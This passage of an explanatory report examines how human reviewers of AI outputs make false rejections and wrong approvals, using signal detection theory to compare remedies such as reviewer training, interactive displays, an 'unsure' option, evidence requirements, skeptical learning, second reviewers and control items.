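| Errors cost the same | 1 | 50% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Drug doses | 99 | 1% | 97% | 39% |

The reviewer in the invented example of 1,000 outputs has the same d′ and a criterion (c) of 0.22. That criterion would be ideal if a wrong approval were about 12 times as bad as a false rejection.

In the drug-dose case, about 88% of the reviewer's objections would be false. The reviewer would still be right to raise them, but the developer would be wrong to train the model on them, because a false rejection used in training can make later answers worse, which does much more harm than a needless phone call to a pharmacist. A hospital can therefore hold back a dose on a slight suspicion, while the developer requires much stronger evidence before labeling the dose as wrong in the training data.

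The oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues allows for this separation. In its "real-time" layer, a radiologist might override a single report, and in its "systemic" layer, developers might retrain the system after looking at many cases. Gaube and colleagues also recommend clear guidelines on when to intervene and tools that simulate the consequences of inaccurate AI support. They describe how oversight would work in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These examples show that people can use the framework to plan oversight, but not whether reviewers who follow the plan make fewer errors.

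### Training reviewers

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether debugging an AI's explanations would teach people when to trust it. In the study, 234 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict, with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and could change their answer. They judged ten reviews, then eight, then another ten. In the middle stage, 177 participants corrected the highlights, said whether the AI was right and received feedback on both. The other 57 judged the same eight without feedback.

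The exercise did not help. Among those who did it, accuracy fell from 67% in the first ten reviews to 63% in the last ten. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%. Both errors therefore became slightly more common. However, the changes did not differ significantly between people who did the exercise and people who did not, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused the decline.

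One possible flaw in the exercise is that the AI misjudged half of the training reviews but only 20% of the others. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people rely on it less. But people's estimates of its accuracy hardly changed. Even before the exercise, they thought it was right about 60% of the time, when the true figure was 80%.

The feedback on the highlights could also teach people to "correct" an accurate explanation of a valid clue. He and colleagues decided by hand how much each word should count, following written guidelines for spotting fake reviews. In one case, the AI had treated "hotel" as a sign of a fake review, and the feedback told participants that the word was neutral. But the highlights were supposed to show what the AI had used, and the word may be more common in fake reviews.

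A better exercise would use clues whose value the researchers had established independently. It would include sound behaviour with strange explanations, and faults would be about as common as in the real work. Nobody knows yet whether it would succeed, but it would at least let people practise telling sound behaviour from faults.

### Telling reviewers how often the AI is wrong

A reviewer who knows that faults are rare should want more evidence before objecting. If a false rejection and a missed fault are equally harmful and d′ is 2.12, the ideal criterion c rises from 1.39 when 5% of outputs are faulty to 2.16 when 1% are. Telling reviewers the base rate could therefore prevent many false rejections by raising their criterion, but it would not make faults easier to recognize.

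In the closest experiments, researchers told people how accurate an AI was, with mixed results. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes one in which this information made people worse at detecting cancer and more inclined to say it was present, which the researchers blamed on over-reliance on the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, describing this as either its accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasizing the risk of error did more to reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions.

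A warning that prevents wrong approvals can also make people suspicious of sound work, as may have happened in one of the dog-breed studies. Giving reviewers a number may also do little to change what they count as a fault, since people who were warned that blue dots would become rare still called more dots blue.

In *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) used signal detection theory in two online experiments where people checked information that an AI had extracted. The first varied what people learned before the review, and the second varied how the display presented the information. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

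### Displays of written reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. All three put the problem beside the solution, summarized the key numbers, gave each variable its own colour and let the reader move through the steps with buttons. One kept the solution as text, another turned it into simple program code, and the third drew it as a graph with lines connecting each result to the numbers it came from.

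The researchers randomly assigned 125 students to one of the four displays. Each student reviewed ten solutions to grade-school math problems and had to identify the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
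| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People using any of the three interactive displays gave significantly more accurate verdicts, and were significantly better at finding the faulty step, than people reading ordinary text. The differences in time were not significant. Finding the faulty step takes more than general suspicion, so the displays probably helped people see the errors.

However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty, a ratio Zhou and colleagues chose to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students. A student who rejected everything would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups. Each student judged only one correct solution, which gives about 30 verdicts per display, and the paper shows those results only in a chart. The study is therefore good evidence that the displays reduce wrong approvals, but it provides very little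 evidence about false rejections. It also cannot show which feature helped, because the interactive displays differed from the text in several ways.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured both errors. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They planted one error in some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people each checked one problem in all six formats. For each trace, they could name a faulty step or answer "No error" or "I cannot determine".

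| Format | Sound traces rejected | Planted errors located | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no reasoning | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

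People missed the fewest planted errors and rejected the fewest sound traces when they read plain step-by-step reasoning, so this format seems to have helped them tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. They also found most of the planted errors when the reasoning was presented as a series of smaller problems, but they rejected more sound traces, perhaps because the format made them more inclined to object. Plans led to more of both mistakes than plain reasoning did.

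The differences in false rejections could easily be due to chance, because each person gave only one verdict per format and some of those verdicts were on faulty traces. The 7.7% rate is consistent with 2 false rejections among 26 sound traces, and the 20.8% rate with 5 among 24. The differences in how many errors people located are larger and more convincing.

The study also suggests that developers should not choose a display by asking reviewers which one they like. More people preferred plans than any other format. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, which had the highest false rejection rate.

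Zhou and colleagues found that structure helped, while Lim and colleagues found that plain reasoning worked best. Both results could be right, because Zhou and colleagues presented the same solution in different ways, whereas Lim and colleagues used different prompts, which changed the reasoning as well as its format. Adding colours and links to a plain solution may make it easier to check, even if asking the model to plan first does not.

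### An "unsure" option

A reviewer who must approve or reject will sometimes guess. An "unsure" option lets them pass a difficult case to another reviewer. Let P be the probability that the model's reasoning is faulty, and let C_a, C_r and C_u be the losses from approving faulty reasoning, rejecting sound reasoning and taking a second look, respectively. If the second look gives the right answer, the first reviewer should approve when P is below C_u / C_a, reject when P is above 1 − C_u / C_r, and otherwise answer "unsure".

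Suppose both errors cost 10 and a second look costs 2. The reviewer should approve outputs with less than a 20% chance of a fault, reject those with more than an 80% chance, and send the rest on. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 and 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, the best verdicts with and without the option are:

| | Without "unsure" | With "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected | 19 | 8 |
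| Faulty outputs approved | 31 | 19 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 7 | 1 |
| Outputs sent for a second look | 0 | 57 |

The option reduces both errors because it moves the hardest cases to someone who can settle them. It would not help a reviewer who is wrongly certain, for example, that an unfamiliar method is invalid. Lim and colleagues offered the option with every format, so their experiment cannot show its effect.

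The benefit of an "unsure" option also depends on how those answers are handled. In their experiment on reading questions, Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. If a developer trains on data scored that way, the option could create false corrections where the reviewer never claimed to find a fault.

### Requiring evidence of a fault

A developer can require reviewers to support each objection with something others can check. For code, this could be a failing test that shows the input, the output the specification requires, and the program's actual output. For a general mathematical claim, it could be a counterexample. For a written solution, it could be the first wrong step and its correction.

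In the invented example, the reviewer rejects 40 faulty outputs and 95 sound ones. Suppose the reviewer can write a convincing failing test for 75% of the real faults but only 10% of the imagined ones. If the developer acts only on rejections that come with a test, 30 correct rejections and about 10 false ones remain. The share of rejections that are false falls from 70% to 24%.

The developer would now miss 20 of the 50 faults, up from 10, so this remedy works partly by making it harder to object. But the false rejection rate has fallen to 1%, and with 60% of the faults still caught, d′ rises from 2.12 to about 2.6. Discrimination improves only if real faults are easier to demonstrate than imagined ones.

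A reviewer's test of code can itself be wrong. A reviewer who misunderstands the specification will write down the wrong expected output, and sound code will then fail the test, so someone has to check the expected output against the specification. The test still turns a vague objection into a narrow question that another programmer can answer.

A diagnosis or a summary may have no equivalent of a failing test, and a strict rule could silence doctors who rightly distrust a model like the pneumonia model but can't yet say why. A sensible compromise is to let an unsupported objection hold back an output and trigger a second review, but not change the model.

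### Systems that question a doubtful label

Skeptical learning is a procedure in which the model may question a label before learning from it. In the version used by Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, the system calculates

margin = P(the model's label) − P(the reviewer's label)

where both probabilities come from the model. If the margin is above a threshold, the system asks the reviewer to check the label. Suppose a model gives an answer a 70% chance of being sound and a 30% chance of being faulty, and the reviewer labels it faulty. The margin is 0.4. Teso and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2, so their system would question the label.

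The CINCER method also shows the reviewer why it flagged a label as suspicious. It searches the training data for the example whose removal would most increase the probability of the reviewer's label. To make the connection easier to understand, it considers only examples that carry the label the model predicted. The reviewer sees the two examples together and can relabel either or both. This is useful because an old false correction may have caused the flag, in which case the new label is right and the old one needs changing.

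Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets, changing 20% of the training labels at random and simulating the reviewer's replies. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for other methods. Only about 5% of its questions were about a pair of correctly labelled examples.

A field test with people was less successful. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (*Help the machine to help you*, 2025) used a simpler version of skeptical learning, without CINCER's examples, in a phone app for university students. The app sent students a question every half hour about where they were and learned to predict the answer from the phone's sensors. After the first week, it also sent questions each evening for two weeks about labels it had flagged as possibly wrong. The researchers received data from 58 students, though many dropped out or often did not reply.

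On most days, the students left more than half of these questions unanswered. When they answered, they accepted the model's label 25% of the time, repeated their original label about 60% of the time, and chose a third label about 15% of the time. On average, the model became no more accurate than a version without the questions.

The students may have been right about where they were, leaving little to correct. Bontempelli and colleagues also suggest that some may have found the questions frustrating and rejected the model's label for that reason. The comparison of the two versions could not show which explanation was right because it used the students' own labels as the standard, so a mistake that a student repeated counted as correct. Missing sensor data also made the models less accurate, which limited how much their questions could help.

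*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) warns that an overconfident model may keep challenging users no matter how reliable they have been, which overloads and alienates them. The field test used a type of model that is less certain about inputs that differ from its training examples, which should reduce this problem.

Skeptical learning works only if the model has learned something the reviewer has missed, and a consistent false correction can remove that advantage. The reviewer described earlier rejects 82% of sound answers that use an unfamiliar method and 80% of faulty ones. A model trained on these verdicts will give any answer that uses the method about an 80% chance of being faulty. If the reviewer falsely rejects another such answer, the system won't question the verdict because it matches the model's prediction. But if the reviewer correctly approves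 one, the margin is about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the system challenges the correct verdict.

The experiments with CINCER used random errors, so they did not test systematic ones. Teso and colleagues suggest that correcting groups of examples over several rounds might help with those. Until someone shows that it does, skeptical learning is best suited to slips and inattention.

### A second reviewer

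A second reviewer can check rejected outputs before they become corrections. In the invented example, the first reviewer rejects 40 faulty outputs and 95 sound ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates examines these 135 outputs without seeing the first one's reasons, and a third decides whenever the first two disagree. If their errors are independent, about 38 true rejections and 18 false ones remain. This takes about 229 extra reviews and removes four fifths of the false rejections, but it also lets through about two faults that the first reviewer caught.

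Reviewers' errors are rarely independent. If each of three reviewers has an 82% chance of rejecting a sound answer that uses an unfamiliar method, the review procedure would still reject 79% of such answers. At least one reviewer should therefore have a different background, and the procedure should send answers that use unusual methods to someone who knows those methods.

The tiebreakers in the data from Berger and colleagues, who had not seen the AI's answer, show how a second opinion can work with real people. The averages give the following estimates for the disagreements among 1,000 decisions:

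| | First person decides after seeing the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 139 | 61 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 26 | 69 |
| Total errors | 165 | 130 |

Second opinions reduced total errors, mostly by shifting the criterion (c), which on these figures moves from −0.63 to about 0.31. Sensitivity (d′) rises only from 0.43 to 0.48. The shift helped because the AI was right in 62% of the disagreements. With an AI that was usually wrong in disagreements, the same procedure would do harm.

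These results also show why the second review should be blind. A second reviewer who sees the first verdict may defer to it or be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Adding a reviewer can also make each one less careful. Gaube and colleagues found a risk in hiring oversight that two official overseers would share responsibility, with neither clearly accountable.

In four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with relevant expertise checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clearer role, more insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers.

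Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into twelve recommendations for interfaces but did not test whether the recommendations reduce errors. Reviewers can have contact with colleagues and still review blind if they record their verdicts before discussing them. The discussion could reveal that one reviewer had not recognized a valid method.

### Known-sound control items

A developer can estimate a reviewer's false rejection rate, F, by mixing outputs known to be sound into the ordinary work and measuring the share the reviewer rejects. The mix also needs known-faulty outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who approves everything would look perfect. With both, the developer can calculate d′ and c and decide whether the reviewer needs training or only a different threshold.

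Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer rejects 5 of 50 outputs known to be sound, the estimate of F is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. If they reject 20 of 200, the range is 7% to 15%. This is precise enough to identify a reviewer with a serious problem, but not to rank reviewers who differ by a few points.

A reviewer who rejects most sound answers that use an unfamiliar method can still have an unremarkable overall false rejection rate of 10%. The developer would see the problem only by calculating the rate separately for each method, and should test reviewers on more answers that use unusual methods than a random sample would contain.

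The control items have to be as difficult as the real work, and reviewers should not be able to recognize them. They must also be sound, and it was not certain that the human patches in METR's study were. Asking reviewers for a reason with every rejection helps separate matters of taste from mistaken claims that the code does not work.

Control items measure reviewers' errors but reduce them only if the developer acts on the results. A developer could show reviewers the outputs they wrongly rejected, reassign certain kinds of work, or use the measured error rates in noise-corrected training. Experiments by Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggest that feedback may also keep reviewers from looking for ever smaller faults as faults become rare. That would reduce false rejections but could increase wrong approvals, so the developer should keep measuring both.

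### Trying a correction before keeping it

A developer can treat a correction as provisional even after several people have approved it. They can keep the old model, train a copy with the correction and compare the two on cases that neither has seen. The answers to these cases have to come from a source other than the reviewers who proposed the correction. Otherwise the test could contain the same mistake, and the model that had learned it would score higher.

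Overall accuracy is often a poor measure of the harm done by a false correction. Suppose that 1% of problems require an unfamiliar method, and that a false correction reduces the model's accuracy on these from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A test on 1,000 random problems would show about 5 more wrong answers, which could easily be chance, while a test on 100 problems that require the method would show about 50 more, which is too many to be chance.

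The test also needs cases from the conditions in which people will use the model. A developer who reversed every correction that lowered accuracy on familiar data would undo genuine repairs as well as false corrections. In the hockey example, testing on messages from another year would show whether forbidding "Stanley" was a repair or a mistake.

Undoing a correction is harder in a neural network than in EluciDebug, because one correction can affect many weights and later training builds on the result. CINCER avoids this problem in its experiments by retraining a small model from scratch whenever a new example arrives, so an old label has no lasting effect once the reviewer changes it. Retraining a large language model this often would be far too expensive. Its developer could instead add corrections in batches, save a copy of the model before each batch, and record who proposed each correction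 and why. If a batch did harm, the developer could return to the saved copy and train again without the false corrections.

Replacing a false correction with the right label works better than deleting it. Teso and colleagues compared CINCER with a version that discarded an old example, instead of relabelling it, when the reviewer stood by the new one. Relabelling consistently produced more accurate models.
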